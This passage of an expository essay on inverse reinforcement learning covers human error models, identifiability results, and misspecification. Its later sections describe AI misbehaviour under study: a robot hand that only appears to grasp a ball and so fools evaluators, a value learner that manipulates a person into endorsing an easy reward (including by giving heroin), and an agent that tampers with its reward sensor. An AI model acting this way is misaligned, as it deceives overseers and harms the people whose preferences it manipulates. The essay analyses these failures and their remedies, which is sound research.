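Any of these maps may be a single network that takes in behaviour and outputs a reward, so the architecture does not show whether the specification is generative or inverse. A more useful test is to change an assumption about people and see what has to be redone. Suppose the designer of the tea system decides that guests tell the truth 60% of the time instead of 80%. Her specification is generative if she can enter the new figure in one place and recompute every answer from it, even if a network does all the computing. It is inverse if she has to revise the answers themselves or collect new labelled examples.

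By this test, neural posterior estimation is generative, because she would edit the simulator and retrain. AVRIL is also generative, because a different view of the doctors' reliability means a different $\beta$ or first term. The face-value rule and a language model's direct answer are both inverse. Dewey's formula could be either, depending on how someone obtained $P_2$.

The same training code can also be used with either a generative or an inverse specification. The demonstrators in Shah and colleagues' benchmark are programs with biases that a researcher chose, so when Schwarzer and colleagues train on them, a generative specification produces the data. If they trained the same network on recordings of real people with assigned tasks, no one would have stated how those people behave, and the specification would be inverse. CWAE-IRL fits neither description. It has a prior over rewards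 and a model of how the world responds to actions, but no component that a designer could edit to make its demonstrator less rational.

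## Where the assumptions about human error go

In the tea example, the designer assumes that guests misreport their taste 20% of the time. A generative specification includes this number in the likelihood, which is called the rationality model when the evidence is behaviour. An inverse specification has no entry for the number, but its designer still needs an assumption about human error.

Suppose she believes that 40% of guests like tea, and writes a direct rule that gives a 0.9 probability that a guest likes tea after "I like it" and 0.1 after "I don't". These posteriors average to 0.4 only if 37.5% of guests say "I like it". Then about 16% of the guests who like tea deny it, and about 6% of those who dislike it claim to like it. She never wrote down these error rates, but her rule and her prior together imply them.

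The same holds for behaviour. After Alice has put off her paper for six days, one designer's rule might give a probability of 0.05 that she cares about it, and another's might give 0.5. The first designer treats delay as a choice and the second allows for procrastination, though neither makes this assumption explicit. However, the inverse designer needs to know only the net effect of people's errors on each conclusion, not how the errors arise, which helps if she can measure that effect.

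### The easy goal inference problem

In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano argued that more data does not remove the need for assumptions about error. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to produce a reasonable representation of what she wants, even an approximate one. Christiano considered this simplified problem wide open.

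The table already predicts Alice's behaviour perfectly, so predictive accuracy, the usual standard for choosing between models, cannot help further. A system that acted on the table would do what she would do, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, it needs a model of her errors to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". For example, the table shows that Alice waits for eight days and then works. She may like working at the last minute, or she may procrastinate and regret it. A helpful assistant would leave her alone in the first case and remind her early in the second, but both explanations fit every entry in the table.

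In narrow domains, people are close enough to rational for a simple error model to work. Christiano says this approach can succeed for driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than completely modelling human behaviour. A principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which no one building an assistant is looking for.

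An inverse specification has the same problem. Its designer has to choose a rule that maps the whole table to probabilities for preferences, and she cannot tell from the table whether the rule's output is right. A commenter on the essay suggested that a system unsure of someone's preferences could try to preserve that person's agency instead. That might limit the damage from a wrong inference, but the system would still have to decide whether reminding Alice about her paper supports her agency or interferes with it.

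With limited data, a model that is wrong about a person's preferences can even predict her actions better than one that is nearly right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could get every day right, but if it is slightly wrong about how the task serves the goal, its accuracy may drop below 99%. The first model then fits the data better but fails when a short-cut to the goal appears, because it predicts that she will carry on with the task.

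One could object that looking more closely at how she works would reveal what she is working towards. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but a model can represent the right mechanism and still predict less accurately. They point to the history of language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built around its grammatical structure.

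Their other example is harder to resolve with more data. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many situations, including hypothetical ones. People who doubt the theory rely on what they know about addiction, and Steinhardt and Evans think this knowledge is hard to turn into formal assumptions. They mention a proposal to give special weight to choices people make after long reflection or expert advice. The proposal itself assumes that people make fewer mistakes when they put more effort into a decision.

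### A rational agent and its mirror image

Mindermann and Armstrong prove a theorem about this difficulty. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is her reward function and the planner $p$ maps reward functions to policies. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A learner observes only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $p$ and $R$ from it.

Every pair has a mirror image. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

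$$-p(-R) = p(R)$$

and the pairs $(p, R)$ and $(-p, -R)$ produce the same behaviour. In the simplest case, $p$ is perfectly rational and $-p$ is perfectly anti-rational, meaning that it always picks the worst option. With the two doors from earlier, where $R_A$ makes left worth 1 and right worth 0:

| Person | Value of left | Value of right | Picks | Goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward $R_A$ | 1 | 0 | The highest | Left |
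| Anti-rational, with reward $-R_A$ | −1 | 0 | The lowest | Left |

Adding more doors or changing what is behind them does not help tell the two people apart, because they make the same choices in every environment. A system that inferred the wrong one would try to give the person what she least wants.

Suppose a designer is 99% sure that people are rational and allows a 1% chance that they are anti-rational. She also starts with an even prior over $R_A$ and $-R_A$. After the person goes left, the two surviving explanations have weights of 0.495 and 0.005, so the probability of $R_A$ is 99%. After a thousand more choices of left, it is still 99%. The behaviour has shown that the person's reward and her planner match, and all of the designer's confidence about which match is correct comes from her prior over planners. As Mindermann and Armstrong put it formally, the likelihood

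$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

is undefined until someone supplies $P(p)$. In the Boltzmann rule, the designer supplies part of it by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. With $\beta = -2$ and the reward $-R_A$, the rule would give the same probabilities for the doors as $\beta = 2$ and $R_A$.

The mirror image is only one of many alternatives. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner therefore learns nothing about the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong also use an earlier result to show how badly a system could do as a result. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for a given reward function. Whatever policy a system chooses, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half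 the largest regret possible in that environment.

A person's preferences are *identifiable* if unlimited data could single them out under the assumed model. The ambiguity between reward and planner remains however many environments the learner observes, which makes it more serious than the identifiability failures IRL researchers had studied before. Some of those are harmless, such as not knowing the scale of the rewards, and others disappear once the learner has seen optimal behaviour in enough different environments.

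An inverse designer can write the rule "$R_A$ with probability 0.99 after left" without mentioning planners. The theorem allows this, and the rule gives a definite answer. But she cannot have obtained the 0.99 from watching people walk through doors. It rests on the same assumption about human competence that the generative designer puts in her prior over planners.

### What a preference for simplicity can do

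Scientists often face many theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong considered whether this would work here, with the complexity of a planner and reward defined as the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They argue that it would not, and they start with three explanations that are easy to construct from any policy $\pi$:

1. The person has no preferences, and her planner outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward.
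2. She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and greedily takes the best immediate reward.
3. She gets −1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and greedily takes the worst immediate reward.

On the first account, Alice waits for eight days purely out of habit. On the second, she wants to wait for eight days and then work, and does exactly what she wants. A short program can build each of these from a description of her behaviour. Any other explanation must also be enough to generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than that description. The three degenerate explanations are therefore close to the minimum length. Most people would accept a different account, in which Alice wants to finish the paper and has certain biases. Mindermann and Armstrong expect this account to be longer, because it has to describe her goals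 and her biases separately. Simplicity doesn't distinguish it from its mirror image either, since adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer.

A simplicity prior removes some bad explanations, such as one that gives Alice a different bias for each day of the week. It also discourages planners that change arbitrarily from one environment to the next. The argument is only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, and Mindermann and Armstrong limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely. But to choose a language that favours the sensible explanation, a designer would already have to know which explanation was sensible.

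Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot learn from observation. They have some hope of finding these, because people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree, so people must already share many such assumptions.

### Evidence that reveals a trade-off

With suitable assumptions in place, some kinds of evidence are much better than others. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. A doctor in an emergency room has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ be the cost she assigns to treating someone who isn't having one, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If the patient's records imply a probability $q$ of a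 heart attack, treating has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$ and not treating has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. She should treat when

$$c(1-q) \le (1-c)q, \quad \text{that is, when } q \ge c.$$

Her preference is therefore the threshold at which she starts to treat. If she treats patients with a risk of 12% and sends home those with a risk of 8%, $c$ lies between 0.08 and 0.12, and she considers a missed heart attack roughly ten times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, from

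$$m \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 185 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. If every patient's condition were obvious, all doctors would treat the same people whatever their value of $c$, and no number of decisions would reveal it. It is often assumed that uncertainty makes preferences harder to infer, but here the inference depends on it.

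The method also tolerates some mistakes. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. She sends home a patient whose heart trace shows a 60% risk but whose blood pressure and heart rate suggest only 5%. An observer who assumes she read the trace will infer that $c$ is above 0.6, as though she cared more about avoiding unnecessary treatment than about missing heart attacks. An observer who knows which information she uses can recalculate each patient's risk from that information alone and recover $c$ as before. If the observer has only a list of possibilities for what she ignores, recovery is still possible under a further technical condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

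This result is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem because Laidlaw and Russell make the kind of assumption that the theorem requires. They assume that the doctor always prefers a correct decision to an incorrect one, which rules out a doctor who wants patients to die but is bad at bringing it about. They also assume that she makes the best decision she can with the information she uses. If she could be even slightly suboptimal in any way, $c$ would not be identifiable even with unlimited data. The observer must also know the true risks, and the proofs cover only single decisions, not the long sequences that IRL deals with. Within these limits, a few plausible assumptions and well-chosen cases can reveal a preference exactly.

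### Learning biases from data

If nobody can list all human biases, a system might learn them instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea. It gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine trying to help him might then delete the draft so that he could write it again.

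The experiments used simulated demonstrators in random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, but only one of them foresaw its own temptations. A myopic demonstrator looked only a few steps ahead, an overconfident one underestimated the risk of slipping, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Each also had a noisy version. The learner modeled the demonstrator with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of a planning algorithm and whose parameters can adapt to the data.

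Shah and colleagues tried two ways of getting around the impossibility result. In the first, the learner saw 7,000 policies along with the true rewards, learned how the demonstrator plans, and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 further policies. In the second, it saw 8,000 policies with no rewards. It began with a network trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together, on the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal. For comparison, they also trained the network to imitate a fixed model, either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and kept it fixed while inferring the rewards. They scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned:

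| Model of the demonstrator | Average over all demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Learned without known rewards, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Learned without known rewards or a starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner, not learned | 71.9% | 98.1% |

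The fifth row shows what we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. Without known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality, 8,000 demonstrations were almost useless. With either one, learning the biases worked better on average than assuming a fixed model.

The last row shows how much using a network lowers the score. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner and the demonstrator was optimal, the score rose to 98.1%. They conclude that approximate planning loses much more than learning the biases gains. Their averages support this less clearly, since the exact planner scored below both successful learning methods across all demonstrators. It did well with some systematic biases, scoring about 96% for both noiseless hyperbolic discounters, so other demonstrators must have lowered its average. The simulated people also had the same bias in every maze,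 which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption because real people may have different habits for different tasks.

### How far a wrong model misleads

A designer who accepts that her model of people is wrong still needs to know how much the error matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the error in the human model with the error in the inferred reward. It measures the model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed policies, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. The learner picks the single reward that makes the recorded actions most likely.

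Hong and colleagues first prove that an almost correct model of a person can still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In any environment with continuous actions, and for any data set and assumed model, some true human policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state but leads to a reward error of more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the recorded actions. Suppose someone can choose any number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees her choose 0.7. She might be unusually likely to choose numbers in a tiny interval around 0.7, but only if her true reward favours numbers near 0. Because the interval is so narrow, this barely changes her overall policy, but it makes the choice of 0.7 strong evidence for a reward that would be unlikely under the assumed model. Hong and colleagues point out that a real person's biases are unlikely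 to line up with a data set in this way.

Their second result requires the probability of each action to vary smoothly with the reward parameters $\theta$, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Informally, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. The expected error then obeys

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{\kappa}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

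where $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy, $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one and $\kappa$ a measure of how strongly the condition holds. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound. They also show that the condition can fail in a simple navigation problem.

A linear bound can still be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that if the person misjudges how the world responds to her actions by at most $\Delta$, the divergence is at most $2|A|R_{\max}\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $800\Delta$, so a misjudgement of 0.01 allows a divergence of up to 8, which is very large for a choice between four actions.

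Their experiments were more encouraging than the constants. In three small grid worlds, the learner had to infer the value of a distant goal from demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping or were too impatient. In the game Lunar Lander, it had to infer the location of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning to fly. In every case, small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this imitation into the assumed model, the estimate of the pad's location steadily improved.

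In that last test, every step brought the assumed model closer to the true one, but a designer who adds a plausible bias to her model can't be sure that it will do the same. The unknown reward was also a single number, and the theory assumes that enough data would identify it, so it doesn't address the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong raised.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for a stronger guarantee. Let $f$ be the assumed model, which turns each reward function into a policy, and let $g$ be the process that really produces the person's behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function $\hat R$ that satisfies

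$$f(\hat R) = g(R^*)$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. They call $f$ robust to $g$ if $\hat R$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Under their stricter definition of equivalence, two reward functions must rank all policies in the same order. Under the looser one, they need only have the same optimal policies. They prove that $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly when the person behaves as $f$ predicts for some reward equivalent to her true one.

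Using the wrong $\beta$ in the Boltzmann rule is a harmless error by this test. Suppose someone with reward $R_A$ has a $\beta$ of 0.5, so she goes left 62% of the time, and the designer assumes a $\beta$ of 2. The learner then infers that left is worth 0.25 more than right, when it is really worth 1 more. It underestimates how strongly she prefers left but still ranks the doors correctly. In later work, Skalse and Abate find that the maximum causal entropy model is robust to an error in the weight that controls randomness but, by the stricter definition, to no other kind. They describe the Boltzmann rule as similar.

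A wrong assumption about someone's patience can also reverse a learner's conclusion about what she prefers. Suppose she values a prize at 3 and a snack at 1. The prize arrives five steps from now, and she discounts with $\gamma = 0.7$, so it is worth $3 \times 0.7^5 \approx 0.50$ to her now, and she usually takes the snack. A learner that knows the value of the snack but assumes $\gamma = 0.95$ will infer that the prize is worth only $0.50/0.95^5 \approx 0.65$. If it can later give her either one immediately, it will choose the snack, though she values the prize three times as much. More observations of the same choice would make the learner more confident of the wrong figure.

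In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of such errors and conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because they add assumptions about how behaviour depends on the reward, which they test on plausible human biases. Both conclusions can be correct, because a better human model will often give a better reward estimate, but good predictions of behaviour do not show that the estimate is close to the true reward.

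### What the evaluator believes

When people score or compare an AI system's work, they may be wrong about what the system did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and the evaluators approved. A learning algorithm built on the assumption that the evaluators saw what happened will infer that they wanted the hand to be in front of the ball.

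Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the approval to what the evaluator believed she saw. They describe each piece of behaviour $\xi$ by a list of features $\lambda(\xi)$, and describe what she believes after an observation $o$ by another list, $\epsilon(o)$. If $R$ gives the value she places on each feature, the behaviour's true value and her score are

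$$G(\xi) = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad G_O(o) = \langle \epsilon(o), R \rangle$$

where the brackets mean that one multiplies each feature by its value and adds up the results. The scores reveal $R$ through $\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ then gives the true value of any behaviour.

In one of their examples, an evaluator scores blocks of computer code, and the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a vulnerability that she fails to notice. If she never notices one in any other block, her scores contain no information about vulnerabilities. A reward function that favours them then fits the scores as well as one that penalises them, even if we know exactly what she believed. The ambiguity disappears if she also scores a block whose vulnerability she does notice.

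Suppose she gives a score of 1 to the block she wrongly thinks is merely valid, and −4 to a valid block with a vulnerability that she notices. A learner with the right model of her beliefs infers that validity is worth 1 and a vulnerability −5, so the first block is really worth −4 to her. A learner that assumes she notices everything gets scores of 1 and −4 for two blocks with the same features. If other blocks have shown that validity is worth 1, its best fit gives a vulnerability a value of −2.5, half the true amount.

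Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs exactly, so Lang and Forré also show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) examines how labellers' beliefs affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's comparisons train an AI system. In a human study, labellers' beliefs about the system's capabilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. Someone who expects a robot to walk a narrow ledge safely may prefer that route, while someone who expects it to fall may prefer the long way round, though both want it to arrive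 intact. In simulations, it was often better for labellers not to assume that the system would act optimally. A designer can therefore reduce misspecification by improving her model of the labellers or by giving them a more accurate picture of the system.

To account for what an evaluator might have missed, a designer using a generative specification can add the evaluator's beliefs to the likelihood, whereas one using an inverse specification has to adjust the conclusion drawn from each score.

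### When the population changes

When only people's preferences change, as in the office where few people wanted tea, a generative designer has to change only the prior. Suppose the tea system moves to a place where only 10% of people like tea, though guests are still truthful 80% of the time. The generative designer replaces 0.4 with 0.1, and the posterior after "I like it" becomes

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{4}{13} \approx 0.31$$

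A fixed direct rule still gives a probability of 8/11. Of 1,000 guests, 260 will say they like tea. The rule implies that about 189 of them do, but the true number is 80.

Someone still has to notice the change and enter the new prior. If guests also became less truthful, the designer of the generative system would have to correct the likelihood too. Both systems would be wrong until she did.

Other changes leave the direct rule correct. Suppose a host in the original population asks people whether they like tea and then invites mostly those who say yes, so that 90% of her guests have said "I like it". Of those, 8/11 still really like tea, because she chose them by their answer alone. About 67% of all her guests now like tea. A generative designer who learned this and raised the prior from 0.4 to 0.67, but still assumed that people are truthful 80% of the time, would get a posterior of 0.89.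 The designer's likelihood is wrong for the guests because selection has changed the relation between their tastes and answers, so the designer has to know why the group is different to know which number to change.

### When the likelihood is wrong and labels exist

The direct form has its clearest advantage when the designer misunderstands people's errors but can check the answers. Suppose that 40% of guests like tea, as she believes, but that they are polite instead of equally truthful. Of those who like tea, 95% say so, and so do 60% of those who dislike it. Suppose also that she can find out each guest's real taste afterwards, perhaps from what they drink when they serve themselves and nobody is watching. In a group of 1,000:

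| | Says "I like it" | Says "I don't" |
|---|---|---|
| Likes tea | 380 | 20 |
| Dislikes tea | 360 | 240 |
| Correct probability of liking tea | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Generative model with 80% truthfulness | 0.73 | 0.14 |

A designer who counts the labelled cases gets the correct figures without knowing anything about politeness. A generative designer who ignores the labels might raise her prior, as before, because more guests than she expected say they like tea. Her posterior after "I like it" would then rise to 0.97, further from the truth.

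The generative designer could also use the labels to correct her likelihood. If she replaces her original figures with 95% and 60%, she also gets 0.51. In the population where 10% like tea, her corrected model gives the right answer, 0.15, while the counted rule would still give 0.51. For a single yes-or-no answer, the labels therefore help her at least as much as they help the inverse designer.

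A generative model is harder to specify when each record contains many related details. Guests who praise the tea out of politeness may also smile and ask for more. A model that treats these signs as independent counts the same politeness three times. To avoid this, its designer has to describe how the signs occur together in people who like tea and in people who don't. A direct rule fitted to enough labelled cases can learn how much weight the signs deserve in combination, without anyone having to explain why they go together. That is enough if the system will serve the same kind of guests in the same setting.

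Such labels are scarce, and some of the most useful-looking ones record outcomes rather than preferences. A hospital eventually learns which emergency room patients had heart attacks, so it can check a doctor's estimate of the risk against what happened. But it has no record of how she should weigh a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment.

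## One model or two when the system plans

A system that acts on what it learns has to predict how people will respond to its actions, and some of those responses are evidence about what they want. An inverse specification gives no probability for what people will say, so its designer needs a separate model to predict this. A generative specification includes a forecast, but the designer may have a more accurate predictor and prefer to use that. In September 2016, in the comments on Armstrong's post *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong, Christiano and Jessica Taylor, another AI alignment researcher, argued about the consequences of using a separate predictor.

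### The claim that a learner will manipulate

In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) argued that agents that learn values have a motive to manipulate the learning, because following their current values conflicts with acquiring new ones. In the 2016 post, he extended the claim to IRL and cooperative IRL. He imagined a system that models a person as perfectly rational and can also predict and manipulate her behaviour. It could force her to confirm, in words or actions, that some very easily maximised reward function is correct.

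In his view, giving the system many rationality models would not help, because the system would steer its choice among them in the same way. It could come to use "bias" and "knowledge" to mean whatever made the learned reward easiest to satisfy. An underspecified model of people and the aim of maximising the learned reward would be enough to cause this, even if nobody programmed the system to resist learning.

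Christiano asked whether Armstrong had ever seen an implementation of cooperative IRL that would do this, and thought that any such implementation would have to be contrived. Armstrong replied by adapting an example from one of Christiano's posts, about a delivery robot that does not know whether its user wants a parcel at home or at the office. Going to the office uses more energy, which lowers the robot's score. If the designer defines wanting home delivery as saying "home delivery" when asked, the robot will try to make the user say it.

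Christiano objected to the definition. He thought it far more natural to write a causal model in which the user's words depend on a preference she already has. He predicted that Armstrong's model would turn out to be very strange if written down formally, and that more natural models would not have the problem.

### Taylor's example with one model

Taylor objected that cooperative IRL treats the person's preferences as a historical fact, which the robot can learn about but not change. She replied to Armstrong with an example in which an AI can either give a person heroin or not. There is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin. Receiving it is worth 5 to them if they like it and −5 if they don't. Not receiving it is worth 0 either way. Whatever the AI does, the person then says whether they like heroin, and their report is correct 80% of the time.

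With this one generative model, the expected value of giving her heroin is

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times (-5) = -1$$

so the AI refrains. It also has no reason to give her heroin as an experiment, because it gets an equally informative report if it refrains.

The same score results if we go through the possible reports. The prior and the reliability match those of the tea example, so the AI expects to hear "I like it" with probability 0.44, and would then believe with probability 8/11 that she likes heroin. Giving it would then be worth $5 \times 8/11 - 5 \times 3/11 = 25/11$. After "I don't", the probability is 1/7 and the value is −25/7. The average is

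$$0.44 \times \frac{25}{11} + 0.56 \times \left(-\frac{25}{7}\right) = 1 - 2 = -1$$

Taylor pointed out that the AI wrongly predicts that someone who has just received heroin will probably say she doesn't like it. The mistake does no harm in this example, because the AI refrains anyway, but a system that kept observing people would see its predictions fail. Taylor asked Armstrong whether he was worried that the AI would then replace its model.

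### Adding a separate predictor

Armstrong answered that he was allowing the AI to predict in advance what giving the heroin would do. Taylor then tried to reconstruct the system he had in mind. In her version, the AI has two models. $P$ is an accurate predictor of what people do. $Q$ consists of a prior over utility functions and a rationality model, and the AI uses it to infer preferences. Let $a$ be the AI's action, $o$ what the person does or says in response, and $w$ the resulting state of the world. The AI gives each action the score

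$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \sum_{w} P(w \mid a, o) \sum_{U} Q(U \mid o, a)\, U(w)$$

It uses $P$ to forecast the response and the outcome, and $Q$ to work out what the response would imply about her preferences.

Taylor gave this formula without calculating a score from it. The following calculation is therefore not hers, though it uses her numbers. Suppose $Q$ keeps the prior of 0.4 and the 80% reliability, while $P$ predicts with certainty that anyone who receives heroin will say "I like it". The only response to consider is then "I like it", after which $Q$ gives a probability of 8/11 that she likes heroin:

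$$\text{score}(\text{give}) = 1 \times \left(\frac{8}{11} \times 5 - \frac{3}{11} \times 5\right) = \frac{25}{11} \approx 2.27$$

Refraining still scores 0, so the AI gives her the heroin. It would do so whenever $P$ assigns "I like it" a probability above 11/18, or about 61%, because giving her the heroin then has a positive score.

The problem is that $P$ and $Q$ are inconsistent. With the weights that $Q$ implies, 0.44 and 0.56, its posteriors average to the prior of 0.4, as they must. The AI instead takes its weights from $P$, which makes the average 8/11. Before acting, it expects giving heroin to raise its estimate that she likes heroin from 40% to 73%, even though it already knows what she will say.

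Replacing $P$ with a worse predictor would remove the inconsistency, but so would correcting $Q$. If everyone who receives heroin says "I like it", whatever her taste, the report is no evidence and the posterior stays at 0.4. The last row of the table shows this repair:

| Design | Forecast of "I like it" after heroin | Probability that she likes it, given that report | Average posterior | Score for giving it |
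|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, reports always 80% reliable | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.40 | −1 |
| $Q$ as above, with $P$ as predictor | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2.27 |
| One model that includes heroin's effect on reports | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1 |

$Q$ is a generative specification, but when $P$ makes the forecasts, the planner uses only $Q$'s posteriors. A designer could replace $Q$ with a handwritten table containing 8/11 and 1/7, and the AI would act the same way. Writing down a prior and a likelihood therefore gives no protection unless the system also plans with them.

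Taylor told Armstrong that if this was his model, it was inconsistent with the literature on IRL and cooperative IRL. She said he would then be criticising a different design, which nobody she knew of had advocated as a good way to learn human values.

### A published agent with two models

Four months before this exchange, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had described an agent with the same structure. Wireheading means tampering with the source of one's reward, as when a chess program alters its sensor to report a win. The agent has a model $B$ that predicts the next state $w$ and the reward signal $r$, and a model $C$ that treats the signal as evidence about the true utility function $U$. In Taylor's notation, Everitt and Hutter's agent scores an action by

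$$\sum_{w} B(w \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid w) \sum_{U} C(U \mid w, r)\, U(w)$$

with $B$ in the place of $P$ and $C$ in the place of $Q$.

In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent can reach a neutral position or lose. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to another, under which losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. Losing therefore has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent should stay neutral. But it can also set its sensor to report 1 whatever happens. A report of 1 in a lost position fits only the second utility function, so $C$ would then give that function a probability of 1. The agent foresees this, gives losing while tampering a value of 1, and does both. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further constraints, an agent of this kind values every action by the reward signal it expects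 to receive, exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner would.

Their remedy is to allow only actions after which $B$ and $C$ give every possible reward the same probability. Everitt and Hutter show in one line why this works. Averaging the posteriors with the predictor's weights gives

$$\sum_{r} B(r \mid w)\,\frac{C(r \mid w, U)}{C(r \mid w)}\,C(U) = C(U) \sum_{r} C(r \mid w, U) = C(U)$$

where $B(r \mid w)$ cancels against $C(r \mid w)$ because they are equal. The agent can still learn from the reward it gets, but it cannot expect any permitted action to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. Applied to Taylor's example, the rule would forbid giving heroin, since $P$ puts "I like it" at 1 and $Q$ puts it at 0.44.

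Everitt and Hutter tested the rule on a toy problem with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with an accurate sensor. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The rule removes the incentive to tamper, but the agent could still tamper by accident.

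Everitt and Hutter's paper partly answers Taylor's point that nobody had advocated such a design. They present the unconstrained agent as a failure, but they build on two separate models and claim that straightforward versions of IRL have the same weakness. Taylor's first calculation suggests that whether IRL has this weakness depends on the implementation, because an IRL system that uses its own likelihood to forecast what people will do has no mismatch to exploit.

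### Liking heroin only when someone forces it on you

Armstrong rejected Taylor's reconstruction. In Armstrong's version, $Q$ is the simple assumption that people always take the best action for them. $P$ predicts that someone who receives heroin will take more, and that someone who doesn't receive it won't. These predictions contradict $Q$ only if we assume a person has one fixed attitude to heroin. They are consistent with $Q$ if people like heroin when someone forces it on them, or if their liking depends on some unrelated event that happens only when the AI forces heroin on them.

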